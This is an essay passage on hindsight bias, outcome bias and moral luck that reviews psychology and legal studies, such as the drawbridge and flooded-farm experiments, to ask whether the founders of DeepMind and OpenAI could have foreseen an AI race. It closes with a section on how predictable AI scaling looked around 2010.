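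The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won thought it highly relevant that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while students who read that the Gurkhas had won thought it much less relevant. People might judge Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind in a similar way. It now looks like an obvious sign that big companies would compete for AGI. If Google had lost interest and closed the lab in 2017, people might cite it as evidence that independent labs tend to disappear quietly into large companies.

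Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending. They overestimated what they would have known. In a third experiment, people who knew the outcome also overestimated what others had known without it. This result matters most for judging the founders, since anyone who says "they should have known" is making the same kind of estimate.

Fischhoff hesitated to call all of this a mistake. There is no agreed true probability for how a single war will end, and someone who learns the outcome may have learned something real about how such wars go. But such learning can't explain everything in the table, because most of these students were given endings that never happened.

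### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) divides the bias into three components. Memory distortion means misremembering one's own earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that events had to turn out as they did. Foreseeability is the belief that one could personally have predicted them. A person can have one component without the others, although they often occur together.

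All three could affect the argument about the founders. Yudkowsky's remark about what he realised on the day OpenAI launched is a recollection, so a critic who wants to use it as evidence about 2015 should look for something Yudkowsky wrote at the time. Hassabis's memory of how unfashionable AI was in 2010 needs the same check.

If an AI race was bound to happen, the founders look more foolish for not expecting it, but it is also harder to say that their decision to start OpenAI caused it. Someone who thinks the race was both obvious in advance and avoidable if OpenAI had never existed needs to explain how it could have been so predictable when it depended so much on one decision.

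How foreseeable an outcome seems afterwards depends partly on who is judging it. According to Roese and Vohs, people who felt in control of a situation that went wrong tend to say they could never have seen it coming, which protects them from blame. Bystanders tend to say they knew it all along. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the 1999 Israeli election, for example, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. So we should expect the founders to understate how foreseeable a race was and their critics to overstate it. Averaging the two sides' estimates wouldn't reliably correct this, because nobody knows whether the two errors are equally large.

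Roese and Vohs also report that hindsight bias is stronger when an outcome is easy to explain, because people take the ease of explaining it as a sign that it was easy to predict. People also tend to settle on the first good explanation they find, which is usually something a person did on purpose. The history of the AI race is much easier to tell as a story about a few famous, ambitious men, several of whom fell out with each other, than as a history of chip prices and research budgets.

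### How large the bias is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an overall correlation of r = .17, where 0 would mean that knowing the outcome makes no difference to people's estimates. Knowing the outcome accounts for about 3% of the variation in those estimates (r²). The researchers called the effect small and thought the bias might be less worrying than psychologists commonly assumed.

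Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, coded 252 effects from 95 studies and found a mean of d = .39. The statistic d is the gap between the average estimates of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual estimates vary. If the estimates follow a bell curve, d = .39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of the people who don't, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The 1991 result of r = .17 converts to a d of about .35, so the two analyses roughly agree.

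An effect of this size changes a minority of verdicts. Suppose a critic would blame OpenAI's founders if he thought the chance of a race had looked higher than 10% in 2015. If he would have estimated 1% or 50% at the time, raising that estimate by a few points doesn't change his verdict. If he would have estimated 8%, it might. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham calculated that the bias would change nobody's decision in some circumstances and could change the decisions of up to 7–27% of people in others.

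Averages like these also combine very different tasks. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for factual quiz questions than for real events and case histories. Judging the founders means judging a case history, so hindsight bias may affect those judgments somewhat less than the averages suggest.

Recent attempts to repeat the original experiments raise some doubt about them. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people with the version in which participants try to ignore the ending, and found a larger effect than the average above (d = .60). Pinto (2024) found no significant difference, and Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded from a preregistered study (one whose plan is published beforehand) that the experiment replicates poorly. The two failures are a good reason not to rely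 heavily on the exact numbers from 1975. I don't think they weaken the general finding much, because it rests on around a hundred other studies with many different materials, though some of those are old and small.

### The drawbridge

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether hindsight changes judgments of negligence by asking 76 Stanford undergraduates about a hypothetical drawbridge in Duluth.

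Each student listened to a half-hour recording, with slides, of six witnesses testifying. The city had an operator on the bridge whenever ships were using the river, but in winter the river usually froze and there was no traffic. If ice or debris jammed under the bridge, the river could flood. An operator could prevent that by raising the bridge. Keeping one there all winter would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1 million of damage. Under the Hand formula, the city should therefore pay for the operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

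Twenty-five students heard all this as members of a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator, and six of them (24%) voted to do so. Another 26 students heard essentially the same testimony as jurors in a trial, but they also learned that the city had not hired an operator and that in the bridge's first winter a loose barge and some ice had dammed the river and flooded a bakery. The judge told them to base their verdict on the probability of a flood given what the city knew when it decided. Fifteen of them (57.7%) found the city liable.

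The remaining 25 heard the same trial with warnings added. The judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and told them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. The defence lawyer asked them to imagine that there had been no flood and that the city had paid someone to sit in a booth all winter for nothing. Fourteen (56.0%) still found the city liable.

The evidence in every version included a memorandum from the city's own Disaster Preparedness Commission, which explained that ice or debris could cause a flood and recommended that the city consider keeping an operator on the bridge throughout the winter. The committee members had copies of this memorandum, and 76% of them still decided against the operator. In a courtroom, though, an internal warning that the city ignored looks terrible. An old email or essay predicting an AI race likewise shows that somebody raised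 the risk. Whether it ought to have changed a founder's mind depends on how convincing it was next to everything else he was reading, when nobody could tell which warnings would come true.

The committee also seems to have judged the evidence more accurately than the jurors. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years (about 8%), and never as high as the new bridge. Something would also have had to get stuck under it. On most reasonable readings, the risk was therefore below 10%, although one retired dock inspector remembered boats breaking loose four or five times in 40 years.

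Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledged limits to their experiment. Their jurors were students who decided alone, and nobody told them that the plaintiff had the burden of proof. A trial may also make people more inclined to assign blame than a planning meeting does. The groups were small, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the gap between the committee and all the jurors runs from about 11 to 54 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller than the reported gap.

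They raised two further doubts that matter more for the founders. One is that people may underestimate things that haven't happened yet. If so, some of the gap between foresight and hindsight comes from complacency in foresight. That would weaken the founders' moral defense but not their legal one, because negligence law holds people only to what looked reasonable beforehand.

Some students may also have chosen a verdict first and a probability afterwards. Jurors who found the city liable gave an average probability of about 18%, and committee members who voted for the operator gave about 16%. Those who decided the other way gave about 7% in both settings. We would see this pattern if people first decided which side of 10% they were on and then picked a number to match. Kamin and Rachlinski thought hindsight was still driving the decision. But a critic who already dislikes Musk or Altman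 could easily do the same thing, blaming him first and then choosing a probability that justifies the blame.

### From outcome to blame

Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, traced the steps between learning an outcome and assigning blame in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. In their main story, Ms. Russel owns a strawberry farm and houses her seasonal workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She has taken precautions in other years. This year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on refurbishing the workers' kitchens. In one version, the river stays low and everyone likes the kitchens. In the other, a sudden downpour floods the houses at night and kills a worker and his two children.

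Participants who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely and Ms. Russel had less reason to expect a dry year. They also judged her more negligent, more blameworthy and much more deserving of punishment. The effect was d = .70 for blame and d = 1.18 for punishment, both well above the average for hindsight bias on its own.

Kneer and Skoczeń then used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Nearly all of the outcome's effect on blame was indirect. The bad outcome made a flood seem more predictable from Ms. Russel's position, which made her seem more negligent for ignoring it and therefore more blameworthy. Once they accounted for those steps, the outcome had no significant effect of its own on blame. They found the same pattern with a second story, about a man who speeds through an intersection on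 a normally deserted highway to test a repaired car. If this chain contains an error, it is in the first step, because people would be right to think Ms. Russel more negligent if the risk really had been higher.

In contrast, about two thirds of the outcome's effect on punishment was direct. Participants wanted to punish Ms. Russel more because people had died, whatever they thought about the risk.

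To test whether the effect on blame was a mistake by people's own standards, Kneer and Skoczeń showed 84 participants both versions at once, with a different farmer in each. Participants who believed that a bad outcome makes someone more blameworthy should have rated the two farmers differently. More than 60% gave them identical ratings for blame, and about 80% for negligence, but only 49% thought that they deserved the same punishment. So most people don't think that luck should affect blame, but they let it do so when they see only one case. We see only one case when we judge the founders, because we can't compare what happened with a 2015 in which OpenAI was founded and no race followed.

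### Outcome bias and moral luck

Hindsight bias and outcome bias are easy to confuse because both make unlucky people look worse. A critic with hindsight bias overestimates how likely the harm was, though the rest of their reasoning may be sound. "Anyone could have seen in 2015 that this would start a race" might be an example. A critic with outcome bias judges the probability correctly but still thinks worse of the decision because it turned out badly. An example is "I accept that the chance was only one in twenty, but look what happened", at least if it is meant as a criticism of the decision.

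Kneer and Skoczeń separated hindsight bias from outcome bias by having an expert witness state that the chance of a flood had been 5%. Participants who read about the deaths then gave about the same probabilities as those who read about the dry year, and the two groups' judgments of negligence no longer differed significantly. But those who read about the deaths still blamed Ms. Russel somewhat more (d = .38). Since the groups' risk estimates were nearly equal, this difference looks like outcome bias.

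Moral luck is a philosophical problem, not a psychological effect. Most of us think people are responsible only for what they can control. Philosophers such as Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams noticed that we also seem to blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who gets home safely, though only luck separates them. If both judgments are correct, something is wrong with our idea of responsibility. The two equally incurious founders from the previous section, one of whom goes bankrupt while the other sets off a race, are another example.

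In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery argue that philosophers have little to explain about moral luck, because hardly anyone really believes that bad luck makes a person more to blame. They wrote two stories, each about a mother who leaves her two-year-old beside a full bath for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna comes back to find her son drowned, while Beth's son is still standing where she left him. People who read only one story judged Anna more harshly than Beth, but when 95 other people read both, the vast majority thought the two mothers equally blameworthy.

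A survey can't settle what people deserve, and the minority who still blamed Anna more after thinking about it might be right. But a critic who relies on moral luck to blame the founders has to defend it openly, and most people reject it when they see the two cases side by side.

The effect of outcomes on punishment is harder to dismiss. Punishment serves purposes other than measuring guilt, such as deterring others, and Kneer and Skoczeń suggest that this is why people think results should matter when deciding it. On that view, founders whose labs did set off a race might owe the public more without being more to blame, much as Lord Radcliffe thought it fair for the cricket club to compensate Miss Stone.

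### Is it a bias at all?

Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, agree that people see more negligence when the outcome is bad, and that this explains most of the outcome's effect on blame. They doubt that seeing more negligence after a bad outcome has to be a bias.

Nobes and colleagues' experiments use a story about a man called Garmess, who comes home, hears noises upstairs and knows that his family is away. He gets his gun, opens his daughter's bedroom door, sees a shadow move and fires. In some versions the intruder is a burglar, and in others he is an innocent family friend. People judge Garmess to be more negligent when it is the friend. The researchers think this may be sensible. Learning that the intruder was a friend makes readers notice a relevant possibility that was there from the start, and realise that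 Garmess should have called out before shooting. Readers who learn that the intruder was a burglar have no reason to consider that possibility.

In their second experiment, with 241 participants, Nobes and colleagues also varied whether Garmess had a gun, a bat or no weapon, and whether he killed the friend or only disturbed a burglar. When he was armed, participants judged him more negligent and more blameworthy if the friend died. When he was unarmed, the outcome didn't significantly affect either judgment. This counts against the theory of the psychologist Mark Alicke and his colleagues that people blame first and then invent the negligence to justify it. Under that theory, participants should also have blamed an unarmed Garmess more when the friend died. Nobes and colleagues don't rule out that blame sometimes also influences perceived negligence.

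Their explanation also accounts for why people rate lucky and unlucky agents alike when they see both endings, because everyone then has both possibilities in mind. So we can't use that result to decide which explanation is right.

I think their account works better for Garmess than for the drawbridge or the farm. The planning committee in Duluth heard half an hour of testimony about floods, and Ms. Russel's river had flooded two years earlier. Participants in those experiments had reason to think of flooding without being told of a disaster, yet the outcome still changed their judgments. Those who learned of a flood might have treated it as evidence that the risk had been high all along, which is a different and better argument. Even then, as Kneer and Machery point out, negligence depends on the probability at the time of acting. After an accident, it might be rational to raise one's own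 estimate of the risk but not to think the person was more negligent.

If a critic of the founders first thought about competition between AI labs when ChatGPT came out, and then realised that the founders ought to have considered it, he may have learned something in the way Nobes and colleagues describe. He still has to show that the founders could have noticed the possibility in 2010 or 2015, and that it was a real risk. A critic who knew about the possibility all along, but now thinks it was much more likely than he used to think, is closer to the jurors in Duluth.

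### What helps

Trying harder to avoid hindsight bias doesn't help much. Kamin and Rachlinski reviewed earlier studies in which researchers urged people to make more effort, offered rewards for unbiased answers or warned them about the bias, and none of these methods worked. So a critic who begins by saying "I know that hindsight is 20/20, but..." has probably not corrected for the bias.

Expertise doesn't reliably protect against hindsight bias either. Researchers have found it in surgeons and other physicians. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less of it among people who were familiar with the task, but Roese and Vohs report that a later analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, which defined expertise more tightly, found no relation. Kneer and Skoczeń cite studies in which a worse outcome affected what legal professionals in France and Germany thought a person had intended or known,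 as well as one study that gives some reason for doubt. They leave open whether outcomes also affect professionals' judgments of negligence. A machine-learning researcher or a judge may know much more than the rest of us about what was predictable in 2015, but we shouldn't assume that either can set aside their knowledge of what happened next.

Kneer and Skoczeń compared three remedies. The table shows how much a bad outcome affected blame (effect size d) with and without each one.

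| Remedy | Ms. Russel's farm | The speeding driver |
|---|---|---|
| Participants estimate the risk before they learn the outcome | .70 → .56 | .52 → .68 |
| Participants read both possible endings, then learn which one happened | .94 → .48 | .52 → no significant effect |
| An expert states what the risk was beforehand | .70 → .38 | .52 → .40 |

Estimating the risk in advance did little to reduce the outcome's effect on blame. Reading both endings or seeing an expert's estimate of the risk helped considerably. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the expert's figure worked best, and it did for probability and negligence, where it removed the significant differences in both stories. For blame, a significant effect remained in both stories, and reading both endings worked better in the story about the driver. Even after seeing the expert's figure of 5%, more than half of the participants in the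 farm experiment gave a higher probability.

The best remedy, an expert's estimate of the risk, is the hardest one to use on the founders, because any figure for the risk of a race was a guess even in 2015. Kneer and Skoczeń point out that many decisions involve risks that no one can quantify even in principle. They also warn that expert estimates are so influential that courts should be careful about whose they accept. An expert making an estimate today would know about ChatGPT and Anthropic, so hindsight would probably bias it. The nearest substitute is forecasts that people wrote down at the time.

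Imagining other outcomes is more practical. Roese and Vohs recommend that people explain how things could have gone differently. In one study, this reduced the bias among physicians who had to give a reason for each of several competing diagnoses. Explaining the alternatives seems to be important. The judge in Duluth only told jurors to think about alternatives, and Kamin and Rachlinski suspect this failed because nobody had to state any. Roese and Vohs suggest stopping at two or three, because someone who struggles to come up with a tenth alternative may take the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome was bound to happen.

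For OpenAI, a critic might write out these:

- Deep learning stalls around 2017, as earlier approaches to AI had, and the donors lose interest.
- OpenAI publishes everything, as it promised, and Google and Facebook respond by sharing more of their own work and agreeing on safety standards.
- OpenAI turns out to be a decent academic-style lab that never builds anything a large company would need to worry about.

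If the critic can explain how each of these outcomes might have happened and still thinks a race was a substantial risk in December 2015, his opinion deserves more weight than it did before. If he can't take any of them seriously, it deserves less, because plenty of sensible people would have taken them seriously in 2015.

I wouldn't rely too heavily on this exercise. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies which tried to reduce hindsight bias did not, on average, show smaller effects than other studies. That average may combine some effective remedies with several useless ones, but it suggests that the effective ones are less reliable than a few successful experiments make them look.

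### From floods to founders

None of these experiments was about the founders of AI labs or a similar case. In the stories, a flood happens on a particular night and does a specific amount of damage, and one person or city could have prevented it with a precaution at a known price. The AI race built up over years through the decisions of thousands of people at many companies, and the founders' share in it is disputed. The participants also spent only a few minutes on a story, or half an hour at most, while a serious critic can spend months reading documents from the time. That reading might make the critic less biased, or it might provide more material for a convincing but biased account.

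We know that several labs are now competing closely to build AGI, so hindsight bias can affect judgments of whether that was foreseeable. We don't yet know whether the competition will end in a catastrophe, so someone who says that the founders should have foreseen human extinction is still making a forecast, as Altman was in 2015. That forecast may be wrong, but hindsight bias can't be the reason, because the outcome isn't known.

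Opinions of the founders will therefore probably keep changing for reasons unrelated to what they knew. OpenAI's launch announcement will seem more reckless than it does today if an AI system causes a disaster in 2030, and wiser if AI cures several cancers first.

The experiments show that people who know the outcome find more fault than people who don't, but the founders may still have been at fault. Six of the 25 committee members in Duluth would have paid for the bridge operator before anything had gone wrong. We also can't subtract the gap of about 33 points in that experiment from the share of people who now blame Altman or Hassabis, because its size depended on a threshold of 10% and on evidence that pointed to a risk close to that. Hindsight would change the verdict on the founders most if the evidence in 2015 of a coming race was mixed, and hardly at all if it was overwhelming or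 almost absent.

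## When the outcome is fair evidence of what was foreseeable

Critics would also be wrong to respond to these experiments by ignoring the race altogether when they judge the founders. If a microwave oven explodes, that is evidence that the oven was dangerous. It is also some evidence that the manufacturer knew, because manufacturers usually test their ovens. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, argues that this inference about the manufacturer's knowledge can be rational, even though it looks just like hindsight bias.

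### Judging what someone else knew

Sanchirico thinks an accident is evidence of what another person knew, or should have known, if that person may have been in a position to know the risk and is now unable or unwilling to say everything he knew. The accident is no help if you are asking what you yourself would have thought beforehand, because then you are trying to imagine not knowing about it.

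His argument has two steps. First, an accident makes it more likely that the risk was high beforehand, just as winning a race makes it more likely that a horse is fast. Second, if someone was well placed to judge the risk, a higher risk makes it more likely that they thought it was high. If they were no better placed than anyone else, the second step fails, and the accident is no evidence of what they believed.

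Sanchirico illustrates this with an experiment that he proposes but did not run. One urn holds 75 red balls and 25 black ones, and another holds 25 red and 75 black. The experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin, shows one ball from it to a group of insiders, and puts it back. Outsiders know that the insiders have seen a ball but not its colour, so they think there is a 50% chance that it was red. Then the experimenter draws a red ball in front of everyone. The outsiders should now be 75% confident that this is the mostly red urn, and the chance that the insiders saw a red ball is

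0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%.

The outsiders have learned something about what the insiders knew, but more about the urn. Likewise, for a critic of the founders, the AI race is better evidence that a race was likely than that Altman or Hassabis knew it was likely.

The founders also had less inside information than the maker of an oven, because nobody can test in advance whether a new company will start a race. In 2010 Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman knew their own plans but had no special insight into what Google or Facebook would do five years later. Some of OpenAI's founders were better placed in 2015, since Sutskever had just come from Google and Musk had invested in DeepMind. They also have reasons to be guarded now, including their reputations and a lawsuit over how OpenAI began. Sanchirico's argument therefore applies better to them than to DeepMind's founders.

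The psychologists Baron and Hershey reached a similar view in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). A judge who doesn't know what risks a decision-maker saw can reasonably learn something about them from the result, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive him. But if the judge already has all the information the decision-maker had, the result shouldn't affect his opinion of the decision.

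In their first experiment, the outcome affected people's judgments anyway. Twenty students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation on a man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The average rating was 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 higher when the result was good.

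Sanchirico objects that the students might have imagined the physician knew more about the patient than they did, which would make the outcome fair evidence. He has a similar doubt about the drawbridge experiment, because jurors could reasonably suppose that the city knew more about its own bridge than they did. But Baron and Hershey still found an effect of 0.48 when the patient made the decision, so special medical knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

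In a 1992 article that Sanchirico quotes, Hershey and Baron described outcomes as a valid but imperfect sign of a decision's quality whenever the decision-maker has, or ought to have, more information than the judge. "Ought to have" covers a founder who never asked anyone about rivals, so his ignorance doesn't make the race irrelevant to judging his decision.

Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism of earlier research rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing that if A leads to B, and B happened, then A must have happened. That is a good objection to treating a bad result as proof of a bad decision. But a bad result is still evidence of a bad decision if bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good decisions do.

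### How far the race should move a judge

In *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, the legal scholar Maggie Wittlin explains how to measure the strength of such evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the outcome if one side's story is true divided by its chance if the other side's is. She imagines 200 decisions, half good and half bad. Three quarters of the good ones turn out well, and three quarters of the bad ones turn out badly. Of the 100 decisions that turn out badly, 75 were bad, so someone who thought a decision was 50% likely to be bad should raise that to 75% after learning that it turned out badly.

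Suppose a judge thinks that the chance of an AI race, as things stood in December 2015, was either 50% or 5%, and that these figures are equally likely to be right. Then he learns that a race happened. Beforehand, there was a 25% chance that the higher figure was right and a race would follow (0.5 × 0.5), and a 2.5% chance that the lower figure was right and a race would follow anyway (0.5 × 0.05). His confidence in the higher figure should now be

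25 ÷ (25 + 2.5) ≈ 91%.

Working with odds is quicker. A race is ten times as likely under the higher figure, so the judge multiplies his starting odds for that figure by ten, and the answer depends heavily on those starting odds.

| Confidence in the 50% figure before learning of the race | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 25% | 77% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% |

Two people can therefore reason correctly about the same race and still disagree about how foreseeable it was. Mentioning the race again can't settle this, because both have already taken it into account. They have to use evidence from 2015 to argue about how likely a race seemed at the start.

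The 91% is the judge's confidence that the 50% figure was right, not the chance of a race. His best estimate of that chance rises from 27.5% to about 46%, and it can't go above 50% because he never considered a higher figure. A critic who says a race was practically certain in 2015 needs some other reason to think so.

How much the race changes the judge's confidence also depends on the two figures he is choosing between. If they had been 30% and 15%, the race would have raised his confidence in the 30% figure only from 50% to 67%.

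Wittlin points out that a less serious harm can be better evidence of carelessness than a more serious one. A careful surgical team almost never leaves a sponge inside a patient, but a patient may have a fatal heart attack after surgery however careful the team was. An AI race seems more like the heart attack. Founders who had consulted widely and thought hard about rivals could also have started a race, so the race is only weak evidence that the real founders failed to do those things.

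### Beliefs on record

Sanchirico treats the outcome as a substitute for knowing what someone thought, so the outcome becomes less useful as better evidence turns up. If a founder wrote in 2015 that he expected a race, we don't need the race as evidence that he did. If he wrote that the chance was 5%, and we have no reason to doubt that he meant it, the race doesn't show that he really thought it was higher. Some of the founders' emails are now public, so it is harder to justify guessing those founders' beliefs from what happened later.

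Where the records are thin, the outcome can help test what a founder says now. Wittlin discusses *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), in which a police officer shot a driver who, the officer said, had reached quickly into his coat as if for a weapon. The driver was unarmed. A majority of the federal appeals court in Chicago thought this was irrelevant because the officer hadn't known it when he fired. Dissenting judges thought it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. The dissenters had the better argument, at least on the officer's credibility. Similarly, if a founder says today that nothing in 2015 pointed towards a race, the fact that one followed is a small reason to doubt him.

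Wittlin adds that using outcomes as evidence gives people an incentive to produce better evidence. A founder who thought carefully about competition in 2015 can publish his notes.

The race may also be evidence of what a founder ought to have believed, even when nobody disputes what he did believe. Suppose he sincerely put the chance of a race at 5%. In Wittlin's analysis, the race counts against him if it makes it more likely that his estimate was wrong, and if being wrong makes it more likely that he was unreasonable. The calculation above supports the first condition, but the second is harder to meet. If a weather forecaster predicts rain and it stays dry for reasons that no meteorologist of the time understood, the dry day isn't evidence of carelessness, because a careful forecaster would have done no better. The founders have the same excuse if the race depended mainly on discoveries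 that nobody had made by 2015, but not if it followed from things they could have learned by asking around.

The outcome doesn't help us decide whether a known risk was worth taking. Wittlin describes a father who bets half the money he is looking after for his children on black at roulette. His chance of losing is 52.6%, and winning wouldn't make the bet more prudent. Counting the result against him would be outcome bias.

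### The labs that nobody blames

Critics study DeepMind and OpenAI because those labs succeeded. Several other companies had similar ambitions at around the same time:

- Jeff Hawkins, Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George founded Numenta in 2005 to work out how the human neocortex operates and to build intelligent machines on the same principles.
- George later left and founded Vicarious with Scott Phoenix in 2010, the year DeepMind began. They wanted to build AI that could learn and reason as generally as a person. Thiel's venture capital firm and Musk both invested. Vicarious moved into robotics, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, bought it in 2022.
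- Marek Rosa, a video-game entrepreneur, founded GoodAI in Prague in 2014 with $10 million of his own money to develop general AI.

None of these companies led a race to AGI, and their founders have attracted little of the blame aimed at Hassabis and Altman.

Vicarious and DeepMind must have looked similar to an outsider in 2010. Both were tiny companies with a huge goal that most researchers thought was silly, and Thiel's firm backed both. If it was reckless to found DeepMind, it was probably reckless to found Vicarious too. A critic who blames Hassabis but not George needs to explain what Hassabis could have known in 2010 that showed his company was more dangerous. Most start-up founders think they have a better plan, and most of them are wrong, so the DeepMind founders' confidence in their plan doesn't show that they knew it was better.

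The comparison with GoodAI is a weaker defense of OpenAI's founders. In December 2015 OpenAI had pledges of $1 billion, a hundred times what Rosa had put into GoodAI, along with famous backers and a research director who was already a leading figure in deep learning. Anyone comparing the two at the time would have expected rivals to pay more attention to OpenAI, so its founders took a larger foreseeable risk.

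Selection also weakens the inference that took the judge to 91%. Suppose people founded 20 similar AGI companies, and each had the same independent chance of setting off a race. If that chance was only 5%, there was still a 64% chance that at least one would (1 − 0.95²⁰). If it was 50%, a race was practically certain. So a critic who waits to see whether any company sets off a race, and then examines one that did, learns much less from the outcome than the judge did. If he started with even odds between the two figures, he should now be only about 61% confident in the 50% figure. If he then learns that the other 19 set off nothing, he should abandon the 50% figure, since it implies that about ten of the 20 would have started races.

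Real companies differ and react to each other, so these numbers don't apply directly to DeepMind. But they show that someone could have been right to expect a race while each founder was right to think his own company probably wouldn't start one.

An outcome can still be evidence even when it is the reason a case was chosen. Wittlin observes that drivers who hit another car while changing lanes are more likely to have been careless than drivers who change lanes safely. The same could be true of founders whose labs set off races. A juror can allow for this by starting from how often drivers in general are careless and then counting the collision as evidence. Starting from how often drivers who crash are careless, and then counting the collision, would mistakenly count it twice. A critic makes the same mistake if he classes DeepMind as the kind of lab that causes races because it helped to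 cause one, and then cites the race as proof that its founders took a big risk.

### Underestimating what hasn't happened

A judgment made before an event isn't automatically right, because people may be too complacent about what could happen. Kamin and Rachlinski called this possible complacency a "foresight bias". Peters noted in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (1999) that researchers had not tested whether estimates made before or after an event are closer to the truth.

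One study that Peters describes shows why this is hard to test. Neal Dawson and his colleagues gave physicians and medical students four real cases. Of those who didn't know the diagnosis, 30% ranked the correct one first. Others knew it but had to answer as if they didn't, and 50% of them ranked it first, so they clearly overestimated how well they would have done. But the 30% figure measures only how often these participants were right, and a more careful doctor might have done better with the same information. The legal standard is what a reasonable doctor would have done, so the right benchmark could be higher than 30%.

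The same could be true of AI. If most researchers in 2010 dismissed AGI only because nobody had built it, they underrated it even on the evidence they had. DeepMind's founders had already rejected the field's opinion of AGI, so they had a reason to ask whether the field was also too complacent about its consequences.

Sanchirico suggests that hindsight bias might even be useful. If people otherwise give outcomes too little weight as evidence, the bias could bring their verdicts closer to the truth. He offers this only as a possibility, and a critic who relied on it would need some reason to think that the two errors in his own judgment were about the same size.

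Even if hindsight gives the more accurate estimate, negligence law doesn't hold people to it. Peters sees one advantage in judging people by that estimate, because those who expect it will take better precautions. That is a good argument for being stricter with anyone who founds an AGI lab now, after seeing what happened with DeepMind and OpenAI. It isn't a reason to think worse of Hassabis, because he can't change the precautions he took in 2010.

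## What could be predicted about scaling

It is easy to think now that anyone should have seen scaling coming, because the graphs are so smooth. But a founder in 2010 or 2015 would have had to make three separate predictions:

- More computing power and data would keep making AI systems better.
- The improvement would follow regular curves, so that a lab could estimate in advance how good a larger system would be.
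- This would eventually produce general ability, and not just better speech recognition, so labs would spend enormous sums on it.

A well-read person in 2010 could have predicted that more data and computing power would keep improving AI systems. Before 2017, though, hardly anyone could have said with much confidence that the improvement would follow regular curves. People still disagree about what scaling means for general ability.

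### More data and faster computers

Faster computers were the easiest part of scaling to predict. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated how much computing the human brain does, then used the trend of falling prices to predict when that much computing would become affordable. In 2009, Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in 20 to 30 years, according to Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2015 and 2016.

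This method leaves out software. By one version of it, computing power equal to a brain's already cost about $3 an hour in 2015, but human-level AI did not exist. Muehlhauser gave such extrapolations very little weight. Estimates of how much the brain computes differed by many orders of magnitude, and most of the AI scientists he had talked to expected software to be the bottleneck. A founder who trusted Moravec and Kurzweil would have been right to expect much faster computers, but had no good reason to think faster computers would be enough to produce human-level AI.

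Research on language gave better evidence. In 2001 most language programs still learned from about a million words of text, although far more was available online. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) tested the effect of using much more text. The task was to choose between commonly confused words, such as "weather" and "whether".

In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill first plotted accuracy for training texts of up to a million words. Accuracy seemed to be levelling off, and a sensible reader would have concluded that more text would help only a little. Then they trained five programs on up to a billion words. Accuracy kept rising, by roughly the same amount each time the text grew tenfold. The worst program with 20 million words beat the best program with one million.

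They also looked at the mistakes one program still made after a billion words. In 42% of them, the nearby words the program used didn't contain enough information to choose correctly, so more text would not have helped. The following year, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* tested their claim and found that even a billion words did not give stable estimates of how common some words are. Someone who read all this in 2010 could reasonably have concluded that data was badly underrated and that it would stop helping before it produced anything like understanding.

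The Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) were more enthusiastic. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, they pointed out that speech recognition and machine translation relied mostly on huge databases of short phrases, and that memorising examples works well when there are enough of them. In a blog post with the same title, Pereira (2009) urged researchers to stop trying to write "extremely elegant theories". Norvig had co-written the standard AI textbook, so this was not an obscure opinion.

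Graphics cards, which turned out to be the hardware that mattered, were also attracting attention. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post of 7 December, Legg (2009) mentioned research in which graphics cards sped up the training of one kind of deep network by about 100 times. So at least one of DeepMind's founders knew before 2010 that cheap hardware was making neural networks much more practical.

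The result that convinced much of the field came in 2012, in the ImageNet competition, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network whose top five guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The three had trained their network in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games, and they wrote that they expected to do better simply by waiting for faster cards and bigger datasets.

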